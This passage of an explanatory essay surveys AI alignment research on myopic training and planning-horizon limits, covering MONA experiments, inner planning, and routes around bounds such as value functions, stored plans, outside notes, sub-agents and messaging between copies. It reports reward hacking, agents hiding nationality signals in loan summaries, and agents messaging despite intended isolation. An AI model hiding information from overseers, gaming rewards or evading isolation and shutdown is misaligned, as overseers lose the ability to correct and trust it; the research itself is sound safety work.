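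In another run, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from a network that always cheated. The network unlearned the cheating in about as many steps as a new network needed to learn the task. Because the agent began with the hack, MONA's success in this run can't be explained by the agent never having tried it.

One other experiment found no difference between ordinary training and MONA. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but did not keep doing it, and ended up bidding as they did under MONA. The researchers attribute this to the training set-up, which had longer episodes and two agents learning at once. The evidence for MONA on language models therefore comes from two tasks of two steps each.

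### How outcomes can leak back in

MONA's protection depends on how the overseer sets the approval score. In the safest method, overseers predict how they would finish the task themselves and approve an action if it would help them do so. This is restrictive because they must be able to carry out the whole plan. In the main experiments, the overseer instead judged how useful an action seemed, assuming the agent would continue the task. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases, since recognising a good step is easier than inventing one.

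An overseer could get better predictions by asking someone more capable, but may not learn the reasons behind them. If a bank used a prediction market to score the loan summaries, traders might notice the hidden nationality signal in one and correctly predict a high reward. The bank would then approve that summary without knowing why it was likely to succeed.

The overseer could also let the task play out and score the action by its result. At the extreme, the overseer would wait for the real outcome and score the action as ordinary training does, and MONA would offer no protection. Farquhar and colleagues tested a milder version on the loan task. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made a decision, and the reward for that decision served as the approval. The agent soon learned again to signal nationality through the summary's tone. It was still trained on one step at a time,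 but the approval now depended on the decision that the signal influenced.

A short training horizon gives little protection by itself. The overseer's approval must also be based on a judgement of the plan that does not depend on whether the plan turns out to work. An overseer who never checks results may approve plans that look sensible but fail, so this safeguard reduces performance.

Heath's reproduction, published in March 2026, tested what happens when the overseer is itself a trained model. It compared five ways of constructing approval in Camera Dropbox:

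- exact approval from a policy that solves the task as intended
- the same approval with random noise
- the same approval with a systematic error
- approval from a model trained to predict outcomes
- approval from such a model after calibration, which adjusts its predicted probabilities to match how often the outcomes occur

For the last two, Heath trained one classifier to predict the probability that an action would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict the probability that it would lead to cheating. Approval was the first probability minus the second. The best run used a one-step horizon, calibrated classifiers trained on 512 examples, and 1,536 steps of PPO training. The agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9 per cent of episodes. With exact approval, the figure in the released data was 99.9 per cent.

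The absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. Heath's runs lasted 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most configurations ran only once. Longer training might have improved the agent or brought the cheating back. The comparison between ordinary training and exact approval also relies on the released data, not a full new training run. The reproduction therefore confirms what the original data contain but does not independently replicate the main PPO result.

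Training a classifier to predict cheating also requires someone to label examples of it. MONA's main attraction is that it should work against hacks that nobody can recognise, so using such a classifier as the overseer would give up part of that advantage.

### What myopic training gives up

An agent that learns only what its overseer can appreciate will miss good strategies that nobody understands. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a brilliant move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players at first took for a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues think that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. In Go this would be only a disadvantage, since the rules define winning exactly. But when the reward is an imperfect measure of what people want, a baffling strategy that scores well may be either brilliant or a way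 of exploiting flaws in the reward.

MONA's designers did not recommend it for the systems of 2025. They thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking before it caused serious harm, so developers should try better monitoring first. They expected MONA to become useful when systems learn strategies that monitors miss, or earlier for developers who can't tolerate even rare hidden failures.

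MONA also offers no guarantee against multi-step hacks, even if training works perfectly. An agent may take the first step of a hack because that step scores well by itself. For example, if the overseer in the programming task preferred short, repetitive tests, the MONA agent would write them to win approval. In the next step it would find that trivial code passes them, and so complete a hack it had not planned.

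A myopically trained system could still stumble on a hack longer than its horizon, so there is no simple proof that myopic training rules out such hacks. Farquhar and colleagues use a small decision problem to show that the effect of a horizon can be irregular. An agent that considers only the next reward takes a path worth 91, while an agent that considers two rewards takes a path worth −91. They argue that stumbling on a hack is much less dangerous than searching for one, because plans that look good but turn out badly are hard to find by accident. This is plausible for long, elaborate plans, but less reassuring for short ones or where many agents make many attempts. None of the experiments measured how often agents stumble on hacks.

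The protection also depends on what counts as one step. If a single action can do serious damage, a one-step horizon does not help. Developers have to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge, and the steps may have to become very small as systems grow more capable. The theorem about incentives describes only what training rewards, so a trained model may still pursue aims of its own that extend beyond one step.

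### Google DeepMind's position

Shah and colleagues published Google DeepMind's safety approach in April 2025, three months after MONA. The approach has two main defences against a system that knowingly acts against its developers' intentions. The first is to train the model well, with better oversight and a wider range of training situations. The second is to limit the damage a badly trained model could do, through monitoring and access restrictions.

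Shah and colleagues list limited planning horizons among "safer design patterns", which are design choices separate from their two lines of defence that can strengthen both but reduce performance somewhat. These patterns also include a structural option, bounded tasks of the kind Drexler proposed. Shah and colleagues are more hopeful about short horizons than about agents that settle for a good enough result, because they expect those agents to lose too much performance.

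Some proponents of myopic training warn that a simple version could produce agents incapable of long-term planning, and they suggest approval feedback as a possible remedy. They think this feedback could work even when the system is more capable than its overseer. For example, a programmer can often see that a test covers an important case without having thought of that test. They accept, though, that a very powerful agent could still exploit the overseer's approval.

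According to Shah and colleagues, developers had not tested most ways of limiting optimisation in the most advanced AI systems. They name myopic training with approval feedback as the notable exception, citing the MONA experiments. Those experiments used a commercial language model, but on two-step tasks, where an overseer has few later effects to judge. The approach needs more experiments to show how much these methods reduce performance and whether they can compete with ordinary training.

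## The case that a useful system will plan whatever limit is set

Holtman's agent simulates only N steps, and MONA's agents learn from one step at a time. Critics doubt that either measure determines how far ahead the whole system plans. When the proposer of the bank-balance agent claimed that developers already know how to build an agent with a one-day limit, one critic replied that they do not, because limiting one part of a system leaves the other parts free to plan.

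The argument has four premises:

- Designers can limit the parts of a system that plan explicitly, but this does not limit the other parts.
- Capable systems usually contain other parts, which training shapes to do well at a task.
- Planning ahead improves performance at many tasks.
- Training tends to keep whatever improves performance.

The trained parts may therefore learn to plan, even if nobody intended it. Inner planning is planning that a trained network does in its own computation, outside any planning component its designers built. The premises do not show that inner planning must happen, since training might find rules of thumb that work as well and take less computation.

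The usual example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Looking ahead helps it predict the next token, just as it helps in predicting chess moves. After "The animal in the cage is", the model should predict "an" if the likely next word is "orangutan" and "a" if it is "tiger".

Some proposed tests of this idea check whether a model gives up accuracy now for accuracy later. One would insert long runs of a nonsense word at random points in the training text, then check whether the model predicts that word more often than it occurs. Such a model would be accepting a poor score on the first nonsense word to get easy predictions afterwards. Similarly, GPT-3 does not fill its answers with "blah", although each new "blah" would be easy to predict after ten or so repetitions. But the inner-planning argument requires only that the model thinks about later words to predict the current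 one, and a model could do that without ever writing "blah".

The argument also applies to systems that learn to imitate human judgement, such as a trained overseer that supplies approval in MONA. Suppose developers train a network to score actions as a careful person would. The network may need only simple associations to score kicking a puppy low and curing cancer high. But a person's opinion of a change to a pension fund depends on what they expect to happen over decades. To predict that opinion accurately, the network may have to work out the same consequences, and its developers would again have a system that might plan further ahead than they can.

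In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, Gillen makes the stronger claim that useful superhuman abilities involve pursuing goals. He once thought that a little fine-tuning would leave a language model close to a simulator, which he considered safe. He now thinks he had failed to consider how capable a useful system would be. If he is right, the systems that most need a limit are also the most likely to plan beyond it. His claim is about systems that outperform people, so it leaves open how much planning a weaker but still useful system needs.

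### When training favours a learned planner

Hubinger and colleagues describe when a network is likely to learn to search through possible outputs or plans. A network doesn't need to search in tic-tac-toe, because a few simple rules produce perfect play. Chess positions vary so much that the best programs of 2019 relied on built-in search. A network without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something similar to play well.

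They explain the difference with a simple model. Suppose a system faces N situations, each of which needs a completely different response. Training can apply P bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. It can use all of them to tune the responses in advance. Or it can use f(x) bits to produce a network that performs x bits of search for itself in each situation, and divide what is left among the N situations. The total applied to each situation is then

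(P − f(x))/N + x

For example, let P be 1,000, and suppose a network that performs 20 bits of search takes 400 bits to produce. With 10 situations, tuning alone provides 100 bits for each, while the searching network gets 60 + 20 = 80. With 100 situations, tuning alone provides 10 bits for each, while the searching network gets 6 + 20 = 26. The searching network comes out ahead once there are more than 20 situations. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, but it explains why they expect learned search mainly in systems that deal with varied tasks.

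"Risks from Learned Optimization" lists several other conditions that favour learned search. Training tends to produce simple solutions, and a general method for solving mazes has a shorter description than a list of every turn in one very long maze. Large networks have more room for a search procedure, and networks with memory can store intermediate results. Tasks that involve predicting people may also encourage search, since people plan, and a network that can represent their planning could reuse the same machinery.

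Narrow tasks, penalties on computing time and a search procedure already built into the system all make learned search less likely. The training process may also prevent it, because networks improve in small steps and a partial search procedure may be no more useful than none.

These conditions cause problems for both kinds of limit. A built-in planner makes it less useful for the network to learn another one, but if designers stop the built-in planner after ten steps, learning another becomes useful again for any task that needs eleven. Training with approval removes later rewards, but it also rewards the network for predicting people, which may encourage the network to learn to plan.

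The proposals try to break different premises of the argument:

| Limit | Premise it tries to break | How inner planning could still develop |
|---|---|---|
| Holtman's cut-off after N steps | Other parts of the system can plan | A learned component estimates what happens after step N |
| Conjecture's small, well-understood modules | A capable system needs large trained parts | Developers rely on a module they do not understand |
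| Drexler's bounded tasks | Planning ahead improves performance | The task turns out to reward longer plans |
| Penalties on computing time | Training keeps planning that helps | Planning improves results by more than the penalty |
| Myopic training | Planning past the limit earns reward | Thinking further ahead improves the immediate result |

Cohen and colleagues do not try to break any of these premises. Their design limits what BoMAI can gain from its plans.

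### Moving the planning elsewhere

Some defenders of myopic systems accept that a useful system will think far ahead. Evan Hubinger is one of them. In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (evhub, 2021), he looks for a natural class of agents that could do everything people want from a powerful AI but would never have a reason to deceive them. He proposes myopic agents, which care only about their own next action.

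His main example is an agent that imitates HCH, an imaginary arrangement in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. Running HCH would take far too many resources, so the agent tries to give the answer HCH would have given. If HCH could make good long-term decisions for a company, an accurate imitation could too.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, objected in the comments that the work itself requires far-sightedness, whatever kind of system does it. His example was an AI that designs molecular machines with planned effects over hours and days. The commenter TekhneMakre compared his position to a conservation law: an AI whose plans produce chosen results far in the future must have reasoned about those results. Yudkowsky and evhub both agreed with this summary.

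Two other commenters turned the objection into a dilemma. johnswentworth expected Yudkowsky to reply that the long-range planning had moved into HCH, which would then be either the dangerous part or, more realistically, the part too weak to do the job. dxu, also arguing on Yudkowsky's behalf, applied the dilemma to the imitator, which would be too weak to be useful if it left out the long-range reasoning and no safer than the original if it copied that reasoning in full. dxu compared the proposal to a perpetual motion machine with extra gears, which make the impossible step harder to find but don't remove it.

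Other proposals also move the planning elsewhere. In MONA the overseer provides the foresight, and in Drexler's model it comes from whoever divides a large project into bounded tasks.

evhub replied that an agent can reason about the future without wanting anything from it. A commentator who tries to predict a chess player's next move may think ten moves ahead, but does not need the player to win. In the same way, the imitator would use prediction and search to work out HCH's answer, and would have no reason to lie now to bring about some result next year. An accurate imitation of a deceptive process would still deceive people, so developers would have to choose a process that does not.

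He conceded that HCH is probably too weak, and suggested more powerful objectives that a myopic agent could still pursue. In one of them, the agent looks for the hypothesis h that maximises

(HCH's prior probability of h) × (probability of the data if h is true)

The agent searches for hypotheses, and HCH judges how plausible each one is before seeing the data. The agent might therefore find a good hypothesis that HCH would never have thought of.

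This reply weakens the claim that an imitator can be no safer than the process it imitates. If the process is trustworthy but takes too many resources to run, an imitator that adds no aims of its own would be useful and could be just as safe. The reply relies on the difference between cognitive and value myopia in *How LLMs are and are not myopic*. But evhub was describing the kind of agent he wanted, and he agreed that simply training a network to imitate HCH would probably produce an agent with a different objective. He guessed that the hardest step would be finding a way to tell whether a given system belongs to the safe class.

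His critics had further doubts. Yudkowsky thought the imitations would be imperfect, and that their errors would be fatal once they did vast amounts of work. TekhneMakre argued that an agent whose only aim is imitation would be very unnatural, because a system has to organise its own thinking strategically to imitate a person well, and that is already a second aim. The system might also seek more computing power to improve its imitation. evhub thought developers could remove this incentive by giving the agent an objective that concerns only its outputs, not the state of the world.

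The dilemma is harder to avoid for a system with a structural limit. evhub's agent can think as far ahead as its task requires, but if a planner limited to ten steps is given a task that needs a hundred-step plan, a person or another part of the system has to supply the plan.

### Supervising long projects one step at a time

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith gives Yudkowsky's objection some weight but doubts that a task which needs long-range planning also needs an AI with long-term goals. He imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but does not know how. An AI suggests one step at a time and cares only about the reward for each suggestion. If the person can recognise good steps, the AI's best way to earn reward is to suggest steps that lead to the money.

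The AI thinks about next year only because its supervisor rewards suggestions that take next year into account. Carlsmith considers this quite a bit safer than giving the AI a long-term goal of its own. If the supervisor is easy to fool, the AI will produce plans that look good but fail, though it will have no reason to design them to help it take power. This assumes, as his example does, that the AI can't seize control of the reward process.

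He thinks much of the research needed to make AI safe could be done this way. A system could write papers under supervision, run short experiments, find bugs in code or test security without optimizing for distant results. People would still be responsible for judging the long-term effects of its proposals.

Carlsmith accepts four reasons for remaining pessimistic. Some important tasks may be too hard for people to check, developers may be unable to control which goals a system acquires, someone may easily turn a short-term system into a long-term one, and systems trained directly for long-term goals may work better. The first is a serious problem for his example, because the person has to recognise good steps in a plan they could not have made themselves. This is often possible in software, where people can run the code, but much harder for a business strategy whose results take years to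 appear.

### Whether short-horizon systems would be enough

Even if short-horizon systems could do most useful work, developers might still build systems that look further ahead, because companies want profits next year as well as good answers today. Carlsmith points out that safety training also involves the distant future. Developers want a chatbot to refuse to help build a bomb even if it would not explode for ten years, although they may train that refusal on short conversations.

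Some computer scientists expect demand for long-horizon systems to be limited. They distinguish work that people can judge when it is finished, such as a bridge design or software, from decisions such as a company's strategy for the next decade. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against a firm run entirely by AI. They think AI would help much more with the engineering than with the strategy, so the firm run entirely by AI would have little or no advantage.

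They argue this partly from the limits of prediction. Sophisticated weather models do much better than simple averages for the next few days, but their advantage shrinks for longer forecasts. If business and politics are similarly chaotic, beyond some point extra intelligence will not improve a plan. They also cite Swedish army tests, on which men in some jobs with long-range responsibilities scored lower than men in professions such as medicine. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to score in the top 0.1 per cent.

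Training on long tasks is also difficult. Suppose an agent receives a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a dead end. It will finish a 10-step task about 35 per cent of the time but a 50-step task only about 0.5 per cent of the time, so on the longer task it will rarely receive a reward to learn from.

Critics answered each part of this case. The test scores are weak evidence because companies also choose leaders for their charisma, contacts and luck. Selecting for these qualities lowers the average intelligence of leaders even if more intelligence would help every one of them. Human scores also cover only a narrow range, so they reveal little about a system far outside it. Long-term plans can still be useful despite chaos, because a company that accumulates money and technology is better prepared for many futures, even if it cannot predict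 which one will happen.

Long-horizon systems might also spread with only a small advantage. One critic thought that almost everyone might use them even if the advantage were no greater than that of having 50 per cent more computing power. The practical horizon could also grow gradually if companies always build systems for the longest tasks they can manage. Developers may even lengthen it for safety reasons. If a system learns to cheat on quick measures of success, they may judge it on later results.

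Using a short-horizon agent repeatedly could have a similar effect. The owner of a one-day trading agent probably wants the balance to keep growing, and would start a new copy every morning. Copies that set up profitable trades for their successors could average more per day over a hundred days than copies that took all the profit at once. An owner who keeps whichever version has the highest average return would then select for copies that happen to cooperate. Critics of this argument replied that today's copy gains nothing by helping tomorrow's, but this selection doesn't require the copy to have a reason to help.

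The computer scientists replied that the outcome depends on how performance and cost change with the horizon. If training becomes much more expensive as the horizon lengthens, and the gains shrink, the most economical systems could keep a fairly short horizon for a long time.

Since then, AI agents have become able to complete much longer tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task a model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for its later Claude Opus 4.5, though a correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and METR warned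 that its tasks could not reliably measure longer times.

These figures measure ability, so they are only indirect evidence of demand. But developers would have little reason to pursue such long tasks if customers wanted only short ones. Sixteen hours is still far shorter than a ten-year strategy, so a practical limit on how far ahead systems plan may yet appear. Any such limit is well above the one-hour tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could manage.

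METR's "time horizon" is also different from a planning horizon. An agent that repairs 200 unrelated faults in a program may do work that would take a person a week without ever planning beyond the current fault. A decision about a pension may take a minute but require planning forty years ahead.

Long tasks often need some foresight, even if a new worker could take over at any point. If notes and files contain everything the newcomer needs, nobody has to keep the whole plan in mind. But someone still has to decide what to write down, which means judging what later steps will require.

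Myers, Ji and Eysenbach aim to train agents on nearby goals, which are easy to learn, so that they also succeed at distant goals, which are hard to learn directly. They call this ability horizon generalisation. An agent that had it could reach goals much further away than any it met in training, so its developers could not assume that short-range training had limited what it can do.

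## Whether limiting one component limits the whole system

A planner that stops after ten steps is usually one part of a larger system. Other parts may store past results, divide a task into pieces, or start a new copy of the planner when the last one finishes. Outcomes more than ten steps away can then influence what the system does, even though the planner never simulates that far. A learned estimate of later reward can have the same effect, as can stored plans that count as one step or messages between parts that each have a planning limit. Defenders of structural limits reply that designers can restrict these routes too, but it is unclear how much useful work the system could still do.

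### A learned value function

Suppose an agent can pay 1 now to receive 10 five steps later, and its discount factor γ is 0.9. An agent that considers the whole future computes

−1 + 0.9⁵ × 10 = 4.905

and pays. A planner that simulates one step and ignores everything later gets −1 and refuses.

Now give the one-step planner an accurate value function. Once the agent has paid, the state it is in is worth 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.561, so the planner computes

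−1 + 0.9 × 6.561 = 4.905

This is exactly the full-horizon answer, although the look-ahead depth is still 1.

Agents can learn such values from updates that each use only one reward. In a common method, the agent revises its estimate for a state by adding the next reward to γ times its estimate for the following state. In the example, the state just before the payout comes to be worth 10, the state before that 9, and the three earlier states 8.1, 7.29 and 6.561. The payout therefore eventually affects a choice made five steps earlier. Training on one step at a time would not make this method myopic unless developers also dropped the estimate of the following state.

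Game-playing programs combine search with value estimates because no computer can search a whole game of Go. AlphaGo simulated some of the moves that might come next and scored many of the resulting positions with a network trained to predict the winner, so the scores took account of the end of the game even though the search usually stopped long before it. Some robot controllers similarly simulate a short stretch of movement, add an estimate of the reward that will follow, carry out the first action and plan again.

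Designers can prevent this by leaving out the value function, as Holtman's design does, or by training one that counts only the next h rewards. With h = 3, the payout lies beyond the third reward, so the state after the payment has a value of 0 and the planner does not pay. With h = 5, it does. The horizon of the whole system is then 1 + h steps, which the designers know before training starts.

Other people's expectations can also act as a value function. The agent that maximises a bank balance one day from now could start a project that pays off in ten years and sell it tomorrow at a price that reflects the expected payoff. Removing the agent's own estimates would not change that price. To prevent this, the designers would have to stop the agent from selling anything whose price depends on the distant future, which rules out a lot of ordinary business. MONA deliberately relies on someone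 else's expectations, since the overseer's approval is an estimate of later benefits.

### Plans that fit in one slot

Limiting a planner's memory buffer may not limit the length of its plans if the buffer can refer to sub-plans stored elsewhere. Suppose the buffer has 4 slots. If each slot holds one action, the longest plan has 4 actions. If each slot can name a stored sub-plan of 4 actions, the longest plan has 16, and a third level raises this to 64. With k slots and L levels, a plan can have k^L actions, so 4 slots and five levels allow 1,024. The planner can use a sub-plan without processing its individual actions, as long as it has a description of what the sub-plan achieves. A limit on look-ahead depth has the same weakness if it counts steps instead of time, because one step can be a whole sub-plan.

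*Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) describes Soar, a problem-solving architecture from the early 1980s that builds its own shortcuts from experience. Each goal in Soar has only three slots, for the type of problem, the current state and the operator (the action to apply). When Soar can't fill a slot or carry out an operator, it creates a subgoal with three slots of its own. Soar may get stuck on the subgoal too and create another, so the stack of goals grows as the problem requires.

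Laird and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle in which eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three frame. Soar first chooses the operator "put the blank in its place". It has no rule for this, so it creates a subgoal to search for suitable moves. Three moves are possible and no rule favours any of them, so it creates another subgoal to compare them, and then a fourth goal to try moving tile 8 to the left. The move works, and Soar discards the two lowest goals. Each goal has three slots, but Soar has twelve when all four goals are open.

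When a subgoal ends, Soar writes a new rule called a chunk. The rule's conditions are the features of the situation that Soar used to solve the subgoal, and its action is the subgoal's result. In a similar situation later, the rule applies at once and Soar skips the search. Laird and colleagues also used chunking to learn macro-operators, sequences of moves that Soar can treat as one. Like the chess players' chunks, a macro-operator lets each slot stand for more.

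A system can also link short plans without storing a long one. Paulander's *Hector* describes a network for chess endgames with one part for king and pawn against king and another for king and queen against king. When the pawn becomes a queen, control passes within one move from the part that promotes the pawn to the part that delivers checkmate. The first part need not represent the checkmate, but something has to make promotion a goal.

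ACT-R, a model of the human mind, has even tighter limits. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) describes a version in which each buffer holds a single unit of knowledge and only one rule fires in each cycle of about 50 milliseconds. However, the memory behind a buffer can be very large, and a later cycle can retrieve something else from it. People can plan for retirement, so if ACT-R is a roughly correct model of them, one-item buffers do not prevent long plans.

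*Decompose, Deduce, and Dispose* (Cheyette, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares a memory-limited model with people playing a version of Minesweeper. Players use numbers that count the mines in neighbouring squares to work out which hidden squares contain mines. The model takes in one clue at a time and keeps in its buffer the arrangements of mines that fit the clues so far. The memory this requires, in bits, is log₂ of the number of ways to choose that many arrangements from all the possible ones. A clue that places one mine among four hidden squares leaves 4 of 16 arrangements and requires about 10.8 bits. With five hidden squares, it leaves 5 of 32 and requires about 17.6.

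The limit that best matched the human players was 13.8 bits, so the five-square clue would overflow the buffer by itself. The model would then lose some arrangements at random and might reach a false conclusion. To avoid this, the model estimates how much each new clue would reveal, how long the clue would take and how much stored information would be lost. If no clue looks worthwhile, the model tends to empty its buffer and start on another part of the board.

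The boards had 12 to 19 hidden squares, which allow at least 4,096 arrangements. People playing freely still averaged 92 per cent accuracy, and a version of the model with unlimited memory matched their behaviour much less closely than the limited version did. This is good evidence that a reasoner with a small buffer can handle a problem too large to fit in it. But Minesweeper tests deduction, not planning over time, so these results don't show how far ahead such a reasoner could plan.

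Designers could close this route by forbidding slots from naming stored plans, limiting the number of levels, or measuring the limit in time. Kralisch's cap on the scope of a scene is measured in time. With a cap of one week, his agent could no longer work from aims for the month or the year. It could still serve a year-long plan if a person or another component gave it a new objective each week.

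Banning stored plans altogether would make a planner less efficient. Laird and colleagues warn that if learning cannot improve some part of a system, that part eventually takes up most of the system's effort. Without stored plans, a planner would have to work out every routine task from individual actions, so it would probably have this problem.

### Memory outside the buffer

The Minesweeper players could also use the board as a memory. In another experiment, Cheyette and colleagues gave 103 people the squares in a fixed order and revealed the correct answer after each guess. Only one group could still see the earlier answers. Both groups began with similar accuracy, but the group that couldn't see them became less accurate as the game went on. The visible answers were always correct, so notes that a system writes for itself might help less.

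Anderson and colleagues make a similar point about geometry, where a proof is much harder without a diagram to look at and mark. In *The Prop-room and Stage Cognitive Architecture*, Kralisch extends the idea to an agent's surroundings, describing landmarks as a kind of "outsourced cognition" that can help an agent keep track of a resource. The agent could create landmarks itself, or start a process that gives a signal when it finishes. For example, it could plant a crop, put up a marker and drop the crop from its current scene until it next passes the marker.

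The architecture also includes a separate memory for maps and particular places, so information can return to the Stage long after it has left. One later idea for the design would let the agent decide how to divide its storage between the Stage and long-term memory. Learning would then partly determine the size of the Stage, unless the designers fixed a maximum.

A language model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, is a fixed limit of this kind. *StatePlane* (Annapureddy, Mulcahy and Thamatani, 2026) proposes a way for a model to work on long tasks without a larger window. The model keeps nothing between calls. Before each call, an outside store selects relevant records and fits them into a fixed number of tokens. After the call, the store may save what happened.

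Annapureddy and colleagues give the example of an agent that helps an investment manager. In one session, the manager sets a rule that the agent may buy more Tesla shares only below $195 or after good earnings. In a later session, the price is $206 and the manager asks whether to buy. The new request doesn't mention the rule, but the store supplies it. They say that StatePlane demonstrates long-horizon intelligence, but they report no results on the six benchmarks they propose.

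*Cognitive Workspace* (An, 2025) describes a more active version, which predicts what information a task will need and retrieves it in advance. In a test with GPT-3.5 and eight documents, this version reused stored material 58.6 per cent of the time. Ordinary retrieval scored 0 per cent because it keeps no working memory between queries and so had nothing to reuse. A high reuse rate does not show that the system planned further ahead.

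StatePlane includes controls that designers could adapt to restrict this route. It keeps records for different users and projects separate, rejects new records that look like instructions, and lets old records fade. The strength of a record of age t is

s₀e^(−λt) + α × (number of times retrieved)

Here s₀ is the record's initial importance, λ is the rate of fading and α is a bonus for each use. The store may delete a record when its strength falls below a threshold. Only the first term shrinks with age, so if α is at least as large as the threshold, one retrieval protects a record permanently.

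To limit the planning horizon, designers would need to give each note a fixed expiry date that doesn't move when the system uses the note. They would also have to stop the system from copying an old note into a new one, because the copy would expire later. Filtering instructions out of the notes would help only a little, since a plan can take the form of a fact, such as "the supplier's contract ends in March".

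A system with access to notes does not necessarily have a reason to write them. Holtman's agent would gain nothing from a note that becomes useful only after step N, so it would write one only by chance or because the note also helped sooner. Outside memory therefore weakens the limit set by a small buffer more than it weakens a cut-off on rewards. But a system would have a reason to write such notes if a user asked for progress notes, or if training rewarded results across several sessions.

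The strictest rule is to delete everything between tasks, as with Drexler's fixed copies. Even then, an agent that acts in the physical world leaves traces, and the next copy could infer from a half-built wall what the last one was doing. Designers can remove such traces from a simulation by resetting it after every task, but they usually can't do this in the physical world.

### Messages between bounded parts

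Several short-sighted modules can make a far-sighted decision together. Suppose five modules each look one step ahead, and each sends one number to the module before it. The last module finds the payout of 10 and reports 10. The module before it multiplies this by 0.9 and reports 9. This continues until the first module reports 6.561 to the one-step planner, which decides to pay. The system reaches the same answer as a full-horizon planner, although no module has looked beyond its own step. Limiting each message to a single number would not prevent this, so designers would also have to restrict what the number can represent.

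ACT-R's modules communicate only through their buffers, so designers would have only a few places to monitor. But a buffer holds only the result of a module's work. A module could in principle compare thousands of long plans and place only "turn left" in its buffer, so monitoring the buffers would not reveal how far ahead the module had looked.

An agent may also build another agent. Holtman calls this the sub-agent problem and says that nobody has found a general way to stop every possible sub-agent in an emergency. An agent builds a sub-agent to increase its own reward, so it has little reason to give the sub-agent its own safety mechanisms. Holtman's design includes an interlock that stops the main agent when its expected reward, including the sub-agent's contribution, becomes too high. If this happens after the sub-agent has started running, the interlock stops only the main agent.

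Holtman discusses this problem for shutdown, but it also applies to planning horizons. An agent that plans ten steps ahead might build a helper because it is useful within those ten steps. The agent would have no reason to give the helper the same limit, so the helper might plan ten thousand steps ahead. Designers could prevent this by stopping the agent from running new programs or starting other AI systems, but much of the work people want from software agents involves running programs.

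Copies that run at the same time or one after another can also pass plans to each other through messages and shared files. Designers can give each copy separate storage and block its access to the others, but this isolation may fail. METR's August 2026 investigation of a July incident at OpenAI found that agents had exchanged messages even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them.

Designers can also set penalties so that an agent expects to lose more than it gains by breaking such rules. Holtman suggests placing alarm sensors around the agent's computer and capping the reward it can earn at each step. Suppose the most it could gain by tampering is B, and the penalty for setting off an alarm is 200B. A plan with a 99 per cent chance of escaping detection then has an expected penalty of 2B, which is more than the agent could gain. The same calculation would apply to an alarm on a forbidden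 message channel. The penalty deters the agent only if the agent predicts the alarm correctly. Holtman also warns that a very large penalty could lead the agent to build defences around the protected area, which might endanger bystanders.

Identical copies might coordinate without exchanging messages, because each could expect the others to choose as it does. They would coordinate toward a distant goal only if their aims extended beyond their own tasks, and restricting messages does not prevent such aims.

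### What remains when every route is closed

A system with all these restrictions has no estimate of reward after its cut-off, takes no step that covers more than a set length of time, keeps no notes between tasks, and cannot message or start other systems. It would still not give up 1 unit of reward now to gain 10 units five steps later, unless a person told it to.

Such a system could still translate a document, check a proof, repair a fault someone has described or suggest the next medical test. For a longer project, people would have to set each task and decide what information to carry over to the next. This would take time, and the long-term plan would be only as good as the people who made it. But they would know where the long-term decisions came from, because they would have made them.

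Designers have to consider the routes together because one can often replace another, so closing only some of them may achieve little. For example, a language model without a value function might read in its notes that similar payments earned 10 later, and pay for that reason.

A small buffer is the weakest limit against these routes, since both stored plans and outside notes bypass it. A cut-off on rewards is stronger if designers measure it in time and add no estimate of later rewards. A nested plan of 64 actions then has to earn its reward before the same cut-off as a plan of four, and the planner gains nothing from a note or message that helps only after the cut-off. Sub-agents and prices that reflect the distant future remain problems even with this limit.

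Developers would also be under pressure to add back the value estimates and outside memory that a designer of bounded systems would leave out. Soar started without any learning, and according to *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022), its later additions include reinforcement learning and memories for events and facts. Its developers wanted a more capable system, and these additions provide such value estimates and memory. StatePlane and Cognitive Workspace likewise exist because people want language models to continue work from one session to the next.

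If designers have to leave one route open, written notes are probably a better choice than a value function. A reader can see from a note that a payment should bring in 10 later, but cannot tell from the number 6.561 which future event it reflects. Notes can still hide information, as the loan summaries in the MONA experiments did. Fixed fields for the goal, action and outcome, like those in StatePlane's records, would leave less room for hidden information than free text, though Annapureddy and colleagues did not test this.

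## Whether networks trained on short-term objectives plan ahead internally

Even if designers close every route between the parts of a system, one part may be a large trained network that plans within its own computation, as the inner-planning argument predicts. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, have begun to test this prediction. Most of them work with language models, because these models are first trained to predict the next token, which appears to be a very short-term objective.

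### What would count as planning

Reports that a network "looks ahead" can mean three things. The weakest claim is that information about the future can be recovered from the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. A stronger claim is that the network uses this information, so that changing it changes what the network does next. The strongest claim, and the only one that describes planning in the full sense, is that the network represents several courses of action, works out where each one leads, and chooses between them on that basis.

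Suppose a chess network is about to sacrifice a knight and will deliver checkmate two moves later. A researcher might be able to tell from the activations where the checkmate will happen, but that information may be a by-product of recognising a familiar pattern. If erasing the information stops the network from sacrificing the knight, the network uses it to choose the move. If the network also represents a quieter move, and does not play it because it does not lead to checkmate, the network is comparing moves by their outcomes.

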